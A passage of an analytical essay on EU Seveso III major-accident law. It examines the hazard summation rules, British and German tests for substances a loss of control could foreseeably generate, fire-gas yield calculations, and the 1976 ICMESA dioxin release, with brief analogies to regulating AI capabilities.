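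People tend to miss the oxidising class. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues used chlorine as an example of a named substance that belongs in only some of the sums, and left it out of the physical one. That conflicts with Note 4, which lists oxidising gases among the physical hazards. On this site the omission would cut the physical total from 0.90 to 0.10. The expert group's answer on chlorine also mentions only its toxic and aquatic hazards, though it adds that the operator may need a similar calculation for section P.

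### Other mistakes, and tools to prevent them

People in industry told Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues that these calculations were "an area of potential confusion", even though Seveso III had barely changed them. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to include in the sums.

Mixtures are the hardest case. When a mixture contains a named substance, Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues generally classify the mixture by its own hazards and use the quantities for those categories, except when the material is almost pure or the entry specifies a concentration. The Seveso Expert Group later took a different view in an answer about methanol solutions, saying that a mixture stops counting as the pure substance once it no longer has the same hazard classifications. A solution strong enough to keep all of methanol's classifications, but well short of pure, would have a lower-tier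 quantity of 50 tonnes under the first approach and 500 tonnes under the group's. The group's answer is more recent and fits the directive's wording better, because Note 2 treats mixtures like pure substances as long as they stay within the concentration limits under CLP.

Operators often lack toxicity data for some ingredients. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues suggest a sensitivity test, in which the operator runs the sums under each plausible classification. If the tier changes, the operator should settle the classification or assume the worst plausible one; otherwise the missing data do not matter. Operators also have to repeat the sums when the EU updates its list of binding classifications, which it does regularly.

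The laboratory built a tool that classifies a mixture from its ingredients and then applies the summation rule, and tested it on mixtures from a major company. HSE Solutions, the regulator's commercial service, will do the calculation for operators who send in their inventories and classifications. For waste, *Prise en compte des déchets dans la détermination du statut Seveso* (2025), from the French risk institute Ineris, provides tables of precalculated concentration limits for each category.

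France also has an official online calculator. According to the French environment ministry's guide for industrial users (2023), it may show a site as upper tier when the site's permit makes it lower tier. This can happen when the operator enters the maximum quantity of each substance but the permit forbids the site from reaching an upper-tier total of 1. For example, a warehouse might fill up with solvents one month and pesticides the next without ever holding the maximum of both at once. The ministry tells operators who get such a result to contact the local inspectors.

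### What the sums assume

The rule treats half the threshold of one substance plus half the threshold of another as equal to a whole threshold of either. This is reasonable for poisons that people inhale together. CLP estimates the toxicity of an untested mixture in a similar way, by adding up each ingredient's concentration divided by a measure of its lethal dose. But Note 4 also adds stocks in separate tanks, perhaps a kilometre apart, that might never escape in the same accident. Apart from the 2% rule, nothing in the calculation depends on where a substance is. The total therefore overstates what a single accident could release at a large site with well-separated stores.

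In other cases simple addition understates the danger. HSE mentions large quantities of two substances that would produce a noxious gas if they mixed. The sums are the same whether the two are kept side by side or at opposite ends of the site. Harm also doesn't always grow in proportion to mass. Wilson's figure for an explosion in the open is about 5 tonnes of hydrocarbon vapour. By that figure, two separate leaks of 2.5 tonnes are probably much less dangerous than one of 5 tonnes.

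Adding quantities also requires a common unit, and a fraction of a threshold is a poor one. In the lower-tier sum for physical hazards, one tonne of chlorine counts as much as 500 tonnes of P5c flammable liquid (5,000/10). In the upper-tier sum it counts as much as 2,000 tonnes (50,000/25), although the relative danger of the two substances is the same whichever tier the operator is testing for.

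The special quantities for named substances distort the totals further. Because methanol's threshold is high, 250 tonnes of it add only 0.5 to the lower-tier health sum, while the same amount of an unnamed liquid with the same toxicity would add 5. Chlorine's 10-tonne quantity reflects its toxicity to people, but the operator also uses it in the physical and environmental sums, which inflates both. If chlorine counted there as an ordinary oxidising gas (50 tonnes) and an ordinary E1 substance (100 tonnes), the invented site's physical total would fall from 0.90 to 0.26 and its environmental total from 0.95 to 0.23.

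A fraction is therefore better read as the share of a legal allowance that a site has used than as an amount of danger. That is enough for a screening test if the allowances are roughly sensible. Anyone adding up scores for different AI capabilities would face the same problem, with less accident history to draw on.

The most questionable assumption is that hazards of different kinds need no adding at all. Adding the invented site's three totals would be unfair, because chlorine would count three times. If each stock counts once, the lower-tier total is:

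8/10 + 8/50 + 500/5,000 + 15/100 = 1.21

A single sum would therefore make the site lower tier. A more extreme site could have 49 tonnes of H2 poisons, 4,900 tonnes of P5c liquids and 99 tonnes of E1 substances, none with a second hazard. Its single sum would be 2.95, but it would still have no duties under the directive.

Separate sums can leave out sites where one hazard could set off another. On the invented site, burning solvent could heat the chlorine tanks until they burst, and the water used to fight the fire could wash the E1 substances into a river. The chlorine would then harm people downwind, and the E1 substances would harm fish downstream. There is a case for leaving sites out only where one hazard can't set off another. A poison in one building and a pollutant in another may have no accident in common, and a single sum would bring in many sites that hold small amounts of many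 substances, along with their paperwork.

The expert group answered a similar worry about the 2% rule by saying that the safety report must evaluate the true hazard of each substance, but only upper-tier operators write safety reports. HSE expects operators who are covered by the rules to consider the dangers from neighbouring premises that are not, so a refinery next door might include the invented site in its risk assessment. The invented site's own operator would have no duty under the directive to study how a solvent fire could spread to the chlorine. Such a fire could also produce toxic gases that are not in the inventory, and the health total is only 0.04 below the level at which the directive would apply.

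## Deciding which substances a loss of control could foreseeably generate

The gases from such a fire may have to go into the sum, because the directive also covers dangerous substances that a loss of control could foreseeably generate. The operator therefore has to decide which accidents are realistic enough to count before finishing the inventory. British and German authorities give quite different advice on how to decide.

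### Three ways for a substance to be present

The definition that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2012 has three parts. Actual presence covers substances on the site, such as the traces of TCDD that formed in ICMESA's ordinary production. Anticipated presence covers those the operator expects to have, such as a delivery due next month or the output of a production line that has not started.

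The third limb covers dangerous substances whose formation is "reasonable to foresee" if a process or a store in any installation on the site runs out of control. An installation is a technical unit where the operator produces, uses, handles or stores dangerous substances, together with its pipework, warehouses, docks and rail sidings. Article 3 does not define loss of control, but it counts substances as present only in qualifying quantities, so a workshop does not become a Seveso site because a small fire there could produce a little poisonous smoke.

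HSE sometimes also uses "anticipated presence" for the products of an accident. The directive's wording is clearer, because "anticipated" suggests something the operator plans for, such as a delivery, whereas the operator hopes a runaway reaction never happens.

### From chemical reactors to warehouses

The rule predates the current directive but used to be narrower. The European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), known as Seveso II, counted substances "believed" to form during loss of control of "an industrial chemical process". That wording covered a runaway reaction in a reactor like ICMESA's but not a fire in a pesticide warehouse, because storing drums on shelves is not a chemical process.

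The 2012 text refers to "the processes, including storage activities" instead of the chemical process, so operators of warehouses and tank farms now have to consider what would form if their stock burned, decomposed or mixed. This is the largest change, because many Seveso sites only store substances.

The standard of judgement also changed. The 1996 wording did not specify whose belief mattered, and an operator who had never considered a runaway reaction could say that nobody believed one was possible. "Reasonable to foresee" is an objective standard, so an inspector can apply it even to an operator who never considered the possibility.

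Seveso II also referred to accidents more loosely in its definition of a dangerous substance, which included any substance that it was "reasonable to suppose" an accident might generate and did not mention chemical processes. Smoke from a warehouse fire could therefore count as a dangerous substance without bringing the warehouse into scope, because scope depended on the narrower definition of presence. In 2012 the legislators removed the looser reference and covered substances generated in accidents in a single definition.

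### The British test

HSE says that a site holding less than the thresholds may still come into scope because of what an accident might generate. Its reason is that the rules should apply according to the hazard a site could pose to people and the environment.

It advises the operator first to work out which losses of control are possible, and then to decide which of those are reasonable to foresee. In British law, according to HSE, "reasonable to foresee" means "something that an average person believes could or might happen". There is no fixed probability above which a loss of control counts as foreseeable. The operator may consider the accident's scale and consequences as well as its likelihood.

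If two substances would give off a noxious gas when mixed, HSE tells the operator to consider how close together they are and whether they are in a few large vessels or many small packages. Two bulk tanks side by side could produce a large cloud after one mistake. If the substances are in small packages at opposite ends of a building, several packages would have to break and their contents mix, so the operator might reasonably not count the gas.

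Operators can start from risk assessments they have already written under other safety law, and they can ask the regulator for its view even if their site is not yet in scope, but they remain responsible for the decision. HSE says that operators in similar circumstances may legitimately reach different conclusions, and that nobody should see this as inconsistency.

That is candid, but it fits poorly with the rest of the scheme. Annex I treats two operators with 10 tonnes of chlorine in a tank the same, wherever they are. If the chlorine would form only in an accident, one operator may have to notify the authority while the other does not have to.

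The average person also knows too little chemistry to apply this test unaided. Few people in 1976 could have said that an overheated batch of TCP produces dioxin, but most would probably have agreed that it might happen at Meda if they had been told about the reaction and the earlier dioxin accidents at other firms. The test gives a sensible answer only if the average person is assumed to know what the operator knows or ought to know. HSE does not state this assumption in its answer, so an operator could argue that an obscure reaction would not occur to an ordinary person.

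### The German test

Germany's Commission for Plant Safety (KAS), an expert body that advises the federal government, addresses the same question in its KAS-43 recommendations. Under these, the operator counts a substance if its formation "cannot reasonably be excluded". The operator therefore needs a reason to rule out an accident, whereas the British test requires a reason to believe one could happen.

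Under KAS-43, the operator can leave a substance out only if two independent technical safeguards or one inherently safe measure prevents it from forming. An inherently safe measure makes formation impossible without relying on a device to work at the right moment. Measures that depend on people, such as training, instructions and supervision, do not count.

KAS-43 uses a store of acids and alkalis as an example. Suppose that such a store has a tank of hydrochloric acid and a tank of sodium hypochlorite, an alkaline bleach. If a lorry driver connects a hose to the wrong tank and pumps acid into the bleach, the two react and give off chlorine. Signs on the pipes and a rule that staff must watch every delivery would not take the chlorine out of the inventory, because both depend on people. Nor would a single sensor that detects the wrong liquid and closes a valve. Adding a second device that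 works on a different principle and has its own power supply could take the chlorine out, and so could removing the acid from the site.

A British operator with the same two tanks would probably count the chlorine, because most people can imagine a driver connecting the wrong hose. HSE does not say how many devices it would take for an average person to stop finding that mistake believable. The German rule is easier to apply and check, and it makes operators in similar positions more likely to reach the same answer. It is also somewhat arbitrary, because it gives full credit for two mediocre sensors but none for a single excellent one.

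Workers at ICMESA stopped the batch at a point that the operating procedures did not allow. Under KAS-43, which gives no credit for procedures, an operator could not have cited them as a reason to leave dioxin out.

KAS-43 also lists the types of plant most concerned. The first entry is storage of pesticides, biocides and sulphur, with a note to consider fires and accidental mixing. Kreutmeier (2017), in the slides *Vollzug der 12. BImSchV 2017*, objected strongly on behalf of BayWa, a large agricultural trading company. He asked whether pesticide stores had really caused widespread problems, and whether the list was a job-creation scheme for needy experts. He contrasted these stores with rubbish dumps and tyre heaps, some of which had burned for weeks. In 2005, some 15,000 tonnes of mixed commercial waste caught fire at a recycling firm in Bernau, near Berlin.

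BayWa had a strong interest in how this was decided, because 15 of the 29 wholesale pesticide warehouses it used were outside the major-accident rules, and counting fire products could have brought some of them in. The waste fires are also weaker evidence than Kreutmeier suggests. They are a good reason to look at waste sites as well, but they do not show that burning pesticides are harmless.

In 1996 the European Union stopped defining the directive's scope by type of installation, because a list of types can omit some with the same hazards as those it names, leaving potential sources of major accidents outside the directive. A list used only to show operators where to look first does less harm, provided nobody reads it as exempting the operators it leaves out.

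### Must dangerous substances already be on the site?

Almost anything that burns gives off something toxic. Upholstery foam, for example, produces carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide. If a foreseeable fire were enough to bring a site under the directive, it might cover many sites outside the chemical industry.

When Germany was putting the directive into national law, the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2016), a set of committee recommendations to the chamber that represents the state governments, warned that the draft ordinance could cover practically any store, including furniture warehouses and DIY shops. Under the draft, it would have been enough that a fire could theoretically form an indeterminable quantity of dangerous substances. The committees proposed to add that the substances must form "in an installation within the establishment". They wanted to exclude stores unless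 the goods in them already brought them under the ordinance.

The environment committee also asked for a change with the opposite effect. The draft counted substances that one could reasonably assume would form, and the committee wanted it to count those whose formation was "foreseeable", to match the directive. This widened the rule, because an operator may foresee a fire without assuming that it will happen.

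Both changes became law and appear in the ordinance's definition, which the Umweltbundesamt (the federal environment agency) reproduces in its *Tutorial Gefahrenanalyse und Störfallrisikobewertung* (2024).

The narrowing did not last long in practice. In April 2018 a working group of federal and state authorities addressed the question in LAI's *Vollzugsfragen zur Umsetzung der Seveso-III-RL im BImSchG und 12. BImSchV* (2018). Germany defines an establishment in a federal act as well as in the ordinance, and the act does not contain the committees' extra words. An ordinance cannot restrict the scope of an act, so the group concluded that substances a business could generate in a loss of control count even if the business is not already under the major-accident rules. However, listed dangerous substances must already be present on site in quantities above 2% of the relevant threshold.

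This answer guides the authorities but is not legislation. Standing committees of the working group drafted it without industry's involvement, and the conference of environment ministers took note of it, according to *Nationale Umsetzung der Seveso-III-Richtlinie* (2018), a notice from BDE, the German waste industry's association.

On the main point, LAI reads the directive better than the committees did. If only sites already in scope had to consider loss of control, the third limb could move sites from the lower tier to the upper one but could never bring a new site in. The restriction isn't needed to keep furniture warehouses out either, because they fit neither the directive's definition of storage (the presence of dangerous substances for warehousing or keeping in stock) nor its definition of an installation (a unit that handles such substances). Oddly, the environment committee recommended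 in the same document that Germany leave the definition of storage out of its ordinance as dispensable.

The 2% figure is harder to defend. LAI takes it from the 2% rule in Annex I but leaves out that rule's condition on where the stock is kept. A small quantity of an unstable chemical could set fire to everything around it, and the original rule would count it in that case.

The filter also has little to do with how dangerous a fire at a site would be. A large DIY shop might have more than 200 kg of unnamed flammable gases, or more than 2 tonnes of garden chemicals in category E1, so the filter may not exempt all the shops that the committees wanted to exempt. A heap of 10,000 tonnes of tyres contains no listed substance, so the filter excludes it however toxic its smoke would be. If the owner starts keeping three tonnes of an E1 pesticide on the same site, the filter no longer excludes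 it, and the substances a fire would generate have to be considered.

Some filter is still reasonable. The directive is about sites that handle dangerous substances, and without a filter every owner of a large building would have to calculate what the smoke from a fire there would contain.

### Safeguards that take a site out of the regime

An operator that assumes its safeguards will work may conclude that the directive does not apply. It then sends no notification, writes no prevention policy and receives no visits from Seveso inspectors. Its conclusion depends on the safeguards working, but the Seveso authority will not check them.

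The consultants Woiwode and Brückner (2025) assessed a planned battery store in Brandenburg for its developer in *Fachtechnische Stellungnahme zur Störfallrelevanz einer Lithium-Eisenphosphat-Batteriespeicheranlage am Standort Kölsa*. They assumed that a fire would burn no more than two containers of batteries, because fire walls and gaps would separate each pair from the next. For one of the two makes of battery under consideration, the toxic gases from such a fire gave a lower-tier health sum of 0.7468. If the fire spread to a second pair, the sum would double to 1.49 and the site would be lower tier. Whether the directive applies therefore depends on the walls and gaps, which did not yet exist when the consultants did the calculation.

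The wording of Article 3 is an argument against any such credit, because it refers to substances that may form "during loss of control". Taken literally, this means the operator should assume that control has already been lost and ask what would form next. A sensor that stops acid from reaching the bleach would be irrelevant, since it only makes the loss of control less likely. The size of the bleach tank would still matter, because it limits how much chlorine can form.

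But other parts of the directive suggest that the loss of control must itself be foreseeable. Under Article 4, the Commission must consider "abnormal conditions which can reasonably be foreseen" when it decides whether to exclude a substance from the list. HSE reads the loss-of-control rule in the same way when it asks which scenarios are reasonable to foresee. This reading is more practical, because a literal one would give the operator no way to decide how great a loss of control to consider.

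The best argument for giving credit is that a test of scope should reflect credible hazards. Without credit, operators would have to assume the worst fire or the worst mixture in every building. Authorities would spend time on sites where a major accident is barely conceivable, and operators would get no legal benefit from making one impossible, for example by moving the acid to another site or building the wall.

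This defence is hard to reconcile with how the directive treats substances already on the site. Ten tonnes of chlorine in a tank count in full, however well the tank is built and protected. The directive defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or situation and a risk as the likelihood of an effect, and the tonnages are meant to measure hazard. It is therefore unclear why two sensors should remove from the inventory ten tonnes of chlorine that two tanks could produce by accident. Part of the reason is that the stored chlorine already exists, whereas the other chlorine would form only after a mistake, so some judgement of likelihood is unavoidable. HSE's phrase about the hazard a site is "capable of posing" could support either side, since a site with good sensors is still capable of an accident if they fail.

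The case for credit is therefore strongest for inherently safe measures. If the acid is no longer on the site, inspectors don't need to keep checking that the measure works. The case is nearly as strong for fire walls, although people do cut holes in them for cables and doors. It is weakest for sensors and automatic valves, which need regular testing and may fail without anyone noticing until they are needed.

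Requiring two independent safeguards helps only if they really are independent. Stirring and cooling, which might have looked like separate protections against a hot spot in ICMESA's reactor, were both off that Saturday because the shift had ended. An operator is inclined to assume that safeguards are independent, and an outside inspector is well placed to question that assumption.

German law covers part of this gap. LAI treats a change that makes a site an establishment for the first time as relevant to major accidents, with its own procedures for notifying the authority or seeking approval. Removing one of the acid store's two sensors might be such a change. The rule covers a sensor that gradually stops working less well, because nobody decides to change anything.

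Authorities may also inspect warehouses under other laws. Of Germany's 178 wholesale pesticide warehouses, Kreutmeier counted 139 with a permit under pollution-control law, which gives an authority a reason to look at fire protection. The other 39 had only building permits. Sites covered by the Seveso regime may not be visited regularly either. Kreutmeier reports that the authority in one north-eastern state had gone 15 years without visiting an upper-tier store of up to about 3,000 tonnes.

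The directive requires notifications only from sites that are in scope, so if an operator wrongly concludes that its site is out of scope, the authority may not find out until there is an accident. It would help if operators that rely on safeguards to stay out of scope sent the authority a short declaration of what those safeguards are and how often they are tested. The authority could then check a sample.

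### Only listed dangers count

The rule applies only to dangerous substances, which Article 3 limits to those that Annex I names or covers by category. However broadly an authority reads "reasonable to foresee", a substance generated in an accident counts only if Annex I covers it, even if the accident happens in an unexpected way.

The categories make this limit less strict than it sounds. A compound counts if it is toxic enough for H1 or H2, even if legislators had never heard of it. Materials without a classification can also count under Note 5. But somebody has to know or be able to estimate how toxic the compound is. This is harder for a combustion product than for a chemical on sale, which comes with its supplier's classification.

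Dioxin at Seveso was well within these limits, since chemists knew the substance, its toxicity and the reaction that formed it. The modern rule requires the operator to foresee only that a loss of control could generate dioxin, so nobody would have needed to understand the hot-wall mechanism that caused it. If nobody had yet discovered that dioxin was poisonous, the operator of the same reactor would have had nothing to add to its inventory. A similar rule for AI would need a list of dangerous capabilities before it could require developers to foresee any of them.

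Some known harms are also missing from the list. When material containing phosphorus burns, it forms phosphorus pentoxide, which causes severe burns to skin and eyes. Woiwode and Brückner leave it out of their sums because it is not classified as acutely toxic, and Annex I has no category for corrosive substances. The directive also does not cover hazards from ionising radiation or accidents that involve no dangerous substance. For example, it does not cover a boiler explosion that releases only steam, even if the explosion was foreseen and kills people in the street.

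## Estimating how much would be generated and adding it to the inventory

Once an operator accepts that a fire or a runaway reaction is foreseeable, it needs to estimate the tonnage of substances the event would generate and compare it with Annex I. For fires, Germany's KAS-43 recommendations let the operator calculate the amount from the chemical formula of the stored material. The amount is harder to estimate for runaway reactions, because their products depend on what was in the vessel and how hot it became.

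### From a chemical formula to a tonnage

The operator starts from the chemical formula of the stored material and applies a fixed formation rate to each element, which is the share of that element's atoms that end up in a particular gas. The operator then converts the result into a yield, the mass of gas per mass of material burnt, and multiplies that yield by the tonnage that would burn.

yield = r × (n/k) × (M of gas / M of material) × 1,000

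Here r is the formation rate, n is the number of atoms of the element in one molecule of the material, k is the number in one molecule of the gas, and M is molecular mass. The yield is in milligrams per gram, which equals kilograms per tonne.

KAS-43 works through the example of bis(2-chloroethyl)amine (C₄H₉Cl₂N, molecular mass 142), a compound used in making some cancer drugs. The formation rates below are the ones that reproduce the published yields.

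| Gas | Formation rate | Yield (mg/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen chloride (HCl) | 99.9% of the chlorine | 512.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) | 30% of the nitrogen | 97.2 |
| Carbon monoxide (CO) | 10% of the carbon | 78.9 |
| Hydrogen cyanide (HCN) | 1% of the nitrogen | 1.9 |
| Phosgene (COCl₂) | 0.1% of the chlorine | 0.7 |

For hydrogen chloride, the calculation is 0.999 × 2 × (36.46/142.03) × 1,000 = 512.9. Most of the remaining carbon leaves as carbon dioxide and most of the remaining nitrogen as nitrogen gas, and Annex I covers neither.

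All five gases are toxic enough to go into the health sum. Phosgene has a lower-tier quantity of 0.3 tonnes, compared with 50 tonnes for each of the others, so 0.7 kg of it adds more to the sum than 97 kg of nitrogen dioxide. Together the gases bring the lower-tier sum to 1 when about 62 tonnes of the compound burn.

### A fire at the invented site

The operator of a general warehouse rarely knows the chemical formula of everything in it, so KAS-43 also gives default yields for mixed goods. Suppose the operator of the invented site, whose lower-tier health total was 0.96, puts 10 tonnes of general goods into a building where a fire is foreseeable. CLP classifies none of these goods as dangerous, so they add nothing to the sums while in storage.

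| Gas | Default yield (mg/g) | From 10 tonnes (t) | Lower-tier quantity (t) | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 240 | 2.4 | 50 | 0.048 |
| Hydrogen chloride | 149 | 1.49 | 50 | 0.030 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 16 | 0.16 | 50 | 0.003 |
| Hydrogen cyanide | 14 | 0.14 | 50 | 0.003 |
| Phosgene | 0.22 | 0.0022 | 0.3 | 0.007 |

The fractions add up to 0.09 and raise the health total to 1.05, so the site becomes lower tier. About 4.4 tonnes of goods would have been enough to make it so. The upper-tier total rises only from 0.36 to 0.38.

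The thresholds depend on how CLP classifies each gas. The EU's binding list puts carbon monoxide and hydrogen chloride in category 3 for inhalation and the other three in category 2, so all five fall under H2. Phosgene and hydrogen chloride have their own entries in Part 2 of Annex I. The hydrogen chloride entry sets a threshold of 25 tonnes, but *Directive 2012/18/EU* limits it to the liquefied gas, so the 50-tonne H2 threshold applies to hydrogen chloride in smoke.

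The listed categories for these gases are minimums, and a supplier with data showing greater toxicity must use the stricter category. Based on some toxicity data, hydrogen cyanide and nitrogen dioxide would fall in category 1, where the lower-tier quantity is 5 tonnes. The health total would then be 1.11, so the uncertainty does not affect the tier.

The 2% rule does not change the result either. For a gas under H2, 2% of the lower-tier quantity is one tonne, and for phosgene it is 6 kg. The operator could therefore try to leave out the hydrogen cyanide, the nitrogen dioxide and the phosgene, but the total would still be 1.04. The operator might also not meet the rule's condition on location, since these gases would exist only during a fire that might spread.

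KAS-43 also bars operators from counting the same tonnes both as stock and as the gas they would turn into. Suppose the site's 8 tonnes of H2 poisons had the same composition as the amine in the example. They add 0.16 to the health sum as stock and would add 0.13 as smoke. A cautious operator counts only the larger figure.

If the site's 500 tonnes of flammable liquid were xylene, the formation rate for carbon would give 211 kg of carbon monoxide per tonne, or about 106 tonnes in all, which alone would bring the health total above 2. Any depot with more than about 240 tonnes of xylene would then be lower tier because of the carbon monoxide it could generate, although Annex I sets the threshold for such liquids at 5,000 tonnes. That threshold holds only if the bar on double counting applies across the three sums, so that liquid already counted as a fire hazard is not counted again as a health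 hazard. The calculation for the invented site follows that reading.

Oddly, however, about 110 tonnes of ordinary goods alone bring the health sum to 1 on the default yields, while an operator could store 4,999 tonnes of xylene and stay outside the directive. The 2% filter in the German authorities' guidance therefore matters a great deal, because it exempts warehouses with hardly any listed substances from the calculation. The invented site cannot use the filter because it has 8 tonnes of chlorine.

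Carbon monoxide is also a flammable gas, with a lower-tier quantity of 10 tonnes in the physical sum. A literal reading of Note 4 would add 2.4/10 to that sum, raising it from 0.90 to at least 1.14. Counting the carbon monoxide in smoke as a flammable gas is hard to defend in most fires, because air dilutes it quickly.

### How cautious the yields are

The default yields and the formation rates appear to be based on different kinds of fire. If 10% of the carbon becomes carbon monoxide, even pure carbon yields only 233 mg/g, which is less than the default of 240 mg/g for mixed goods. At the formation rate for hydrogen cyanide, goods would have to be nearly three-quarters nitrogen to reach the default yield. The defaults must therefore be based on a fire with less air, in which more of the material burns incompletely. That is a reasonable precaution for a closed building, but it means an operator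 can reduce its total by identifying its goods and using the formula.

The default for hydrogen chloride implies that the goods are about 14.5% chlorine by weight, as if a quarter of the stock were PVC. That is far too much for a store of paper or timber. The choice would not matter on the invented site, since carbon monoxide alone takes the total just past 1.

The convention has a more drastic effect for methyl isocyanate. At the conventional yield of 30 mg/g, burning five tonnes of pesticide would generate 150 kg, the upper-tier quantity. A few pallets of one product could therefore take a farm supplier from having no duties to having to write a safety report.

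According to *A screening tool to prioritize public health risk*, 30 to 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped at Bhopal. A fire would have to consume at least 1,000 tonnes of pesticide to generate as much at that yield. The gas is flammable, so the amount that leaves a building depends on how much of it does not burn. A single yield cannot reflect the difference between a smouldering heap and a fierce fire with plenty of air.

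British safety scientists instead estimate the dose of toxic smoke that people nearby would receive. Atkinson and Briggs (2019), in *Assessment of Toxic Risks from Warehouse Fires*, assume that a fire consumes a warehouse in three hours and that neighbours breathe the smoke for 30 minutes before they escape or are evacuated. Between 0.1% and 10% of each stored poison spreads without burning, depending on its container, its physical form, how high it is stacked and how much heat the goods around it give off. The method is for assessing risk, not for setting a site's tier.

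It starts with a screening index:

index = 0.59/(U × W²) × f × (M/1,800) × (1,000/ATE) × ½

U is the wind speed in metres per second, W the width of the warehouse in metres, f the fraction dispersed and M the mass of toxic stock in kilograms. ATE is the concentration, in milligrams per litre, estimated to kill half of a group of test animals in four hours. For screening, the operator uses a wind speed of 10 m/s and a dispersed fraction of 0.1. If the invented site's 8 tonnes of H2 poisons are in category 2 and stand in a warehouse 30 metres wide, the index is 0.29. If the index is below 1 and the roof has enough planned ventilation, even people very close to the building have almost no chance of receiving a dose that would seriously injure some of those exposed.

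The index covers only poisons that spread unburnt. For hydrogen chloride formed in the fire, Atkinson and Briggs use nearly the same chemistry as KAS-43 and assume all the chlorine becomes hydrogen chloride. But they normally do this calculation only if chlorine makes up more than 25% by weight of the most heavily chlorinated sixth of the store. Goods that matched the German default would fall well below that.

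In one of Atkinson and Briggs's examples, a warehouse holds 1,500 tonnes of combustible goods, and the worst 250 tonnes are 35% chlorine. By KAS-43's rates, those 250 tonnes would form 90 tonnes of hydrogen chloride, almost twice the lower-tier quantity. Atkinson and Briggs find that the smoke would not reach the concentration for serious injury even in high winds, although an area up to about 500 metres downwind would need urgent evacuation. They use a release rate of 83 kg per second, which is too high because their own formula gives 50 for the stock they describe. The lower rate shortens the evacuation distance to roughly 400 metres and strengthens their conclusion.

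They also know of no deaths outside a site from a chemical warehouse fire. The heat of a large fire lifts most of the smoke over the people nearby, which a tonnage does not reflect. The German result is still cautious rather than absurd, because an evacuation on this scale is a serious event.

The German total also adds up gas that forms over several hours. Annex I counts only what is present at any one time, and the wind carries smoke away while the fire burns. If the operator of the invented site counted only the gas from the worst half-hour of a steady three-hour fire, the goods would add 0.015 and the site's total would stay below the threshold of 1, at 0.975. The argument for counting all the gas is that the directive counts a chlorine tank in full even if a leak would take hours to empty it.

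### What a runaway reaction would form

Fixed rates per element do not work for a reactor. Its contents react at a few hundred degrees instead of burning, and many of the products are large molecules whose toxicity depends on their structure. The same chlorine can end up in hydrogen chloride, which has an upper-tier quantity of 200 tonnes, or in TCDD, for which the quantity is 1 kilogram.

Chemists begin with stoichiometry, which counts the atoms in a reaction to find the most of a substance that could form, before any experiment is run. At Seveso, two molecules of the sodium salt of trichlorophenol joined to make one molecule of TCDD and two of common salt. The molecular masses are 219.4 for the trichlorophenol salt and 322 for TCDD, so one tonne of the trichlorophenol salt can form at most 322/(2 × 219.4) = 0.73 tonnes of TCDD. The actual amount will be far lower. AI developers can't calculate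 a similar maximum, because no conserved quantity limits which capabilities a training run can produce.

The next step is calorimetry, the measurement of heat. A chemist warms a small sample in an insulated cell and records the temperature at which it begins to heat itself, how fast the temperature climbs and how much pressure builds up. These measurements show whether a cooling failure could bring the batch into the temperature range where an unwanted reaction occurs, and how long it might stay there.

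To learn what forms, the chemist heats more samples to those temperatures, with and without air. Gas chromatography separates the products and mass spectrometry identifies them from the masses of their fragments. Multiplying each product's fraction of the sample by the mass of the batch gives the amount to compare with Annex I. *Inherent safety of substances* (Barontini, 2009) combined such experiments with a method for screening the products' hazards, and found the combination useful in several case studies. Chemists have run similar tests on the brominated flame retardants in circuit boards.

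Such results depend on the test conditions. A sample of a few grams heats evenly, whereas at ICMESA the reaction began in a thin layer at the surface of a batch of several tonnes. A laboratory that tested the mixture only at its last recorded temperature of 158°C would have missed the runaway. The analyst must also look for the right compounds at low enough concentrations. One kilogram of TCDD in a four-tonne batch is 0.025% of the mass, which a general survey of the main products could easily miss.

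An operator without test data can use a published release rate for some stored chemicals that decompose when heated. Atkinson and Briggs assume that swimming-pool chemicals and similar products give off 50 grams of chlorine per second for every tonne in the fire. At that rate, each tonne gives off 90 kg in half an hour, so about 111 tonnes would produce 10 tonnes of chlorine, its lower-tier quantity. For ammonium nitrate and other nitrates, they assume 20 grams of nitrogen dioxide per second per tonne.

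### Whether the Seveso reactor would qualify today

Almost every estimate of the TCDD released in 1976 is above the modern threshold of one kilogram. *A screening tool to prioritize public health risk* gives about 2 kg, and the later estimates by Eskenazi and colleagues and by Consonni and colleagues are at least 15 kg. Only the bottom of the early range, 0.25 kg, is below the threshold. These estimates cover only the TCDD that escaped. The amount generated must have been at least as large, and some TCDD probably stayed in the vessel.

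An operator would have to make its estimate before any accident, without these figures. A stoichiometric calculation would have been enough to justify concern. If a batch contained one tonne of the trichlorophenol salt, only 0.14% of it would have to combine in pairs to form a kilogram of TCDD. ICMESA knew of this side reaction and knew that heat drove it, so it could not have ruled out a conversion that small without testing an overheated sample.

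If the overheating itself was foreseeable, the plant would almost certainly qualify today. It would go directly into the upper tier, so the company would have to send its neighbours safety advice before any accident.

The fire method would have given the wrong answer here. KAS-43 lets operators treat dioxins as negligible in a full fire, which is plausible because very hot flames destroy most of the dioxin that forms. But the margin is not wide for a large store, because 10,000 tonnes of burning goods would produce one kilogram of dioxin at a yield of 0.1 mg per kilogram burnt. The convention does not justify ignoring dioxins from a reactor at 230°C or a heap of waste that smoulders for days.

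### Must a generated substance reach its threshold alone?

ICMESA's dioxin alone would have exceeded its threshold. The fire gases on the invented site matter only if the operator may add them to the stock, which the directive does not clearly allow.

Article 3 covers substances that a loss of control may generate "in quantities equal to or exceeding the qualifying quantities" in Annex I. Unlike the article's definitions of the two tiers, this provision does not refer to the summation rule. The natural reading is that a generated substance counts as present only if it reaches its own threshold. On that reading, the invented site would stay outside the directive, because even the carbon monoxide is below 5% of its threshold.

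Latvia's regulation, on the official law site Likumi.lv, makes this reading more explicit by requiring that the "quantity of such substances" reach the threshold. The Scottish Government's *Planning Circular 3/2015* (2015) describes a similar rule for the consent that sites need under planning law, which uses mostly the same quantities. In its example, substances W, X and Y could react in an accident to produce substance S. The operator needs consent if S might form at or above its controlled quantity, and the consent covers W, X and Y rather than S.

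The Scottish rule turns a threshold for the product into a threshold for the ingredients, which an inspector can check against delivery notes. In KAS-43's example, burning about 97 tonnes of the amine generates enough hydrogen chloride to reach the 50-tonne threshold, so the amine's controlled quantity would be 97 tonnes. The figure was 62 tonnes when all five gases were added together.

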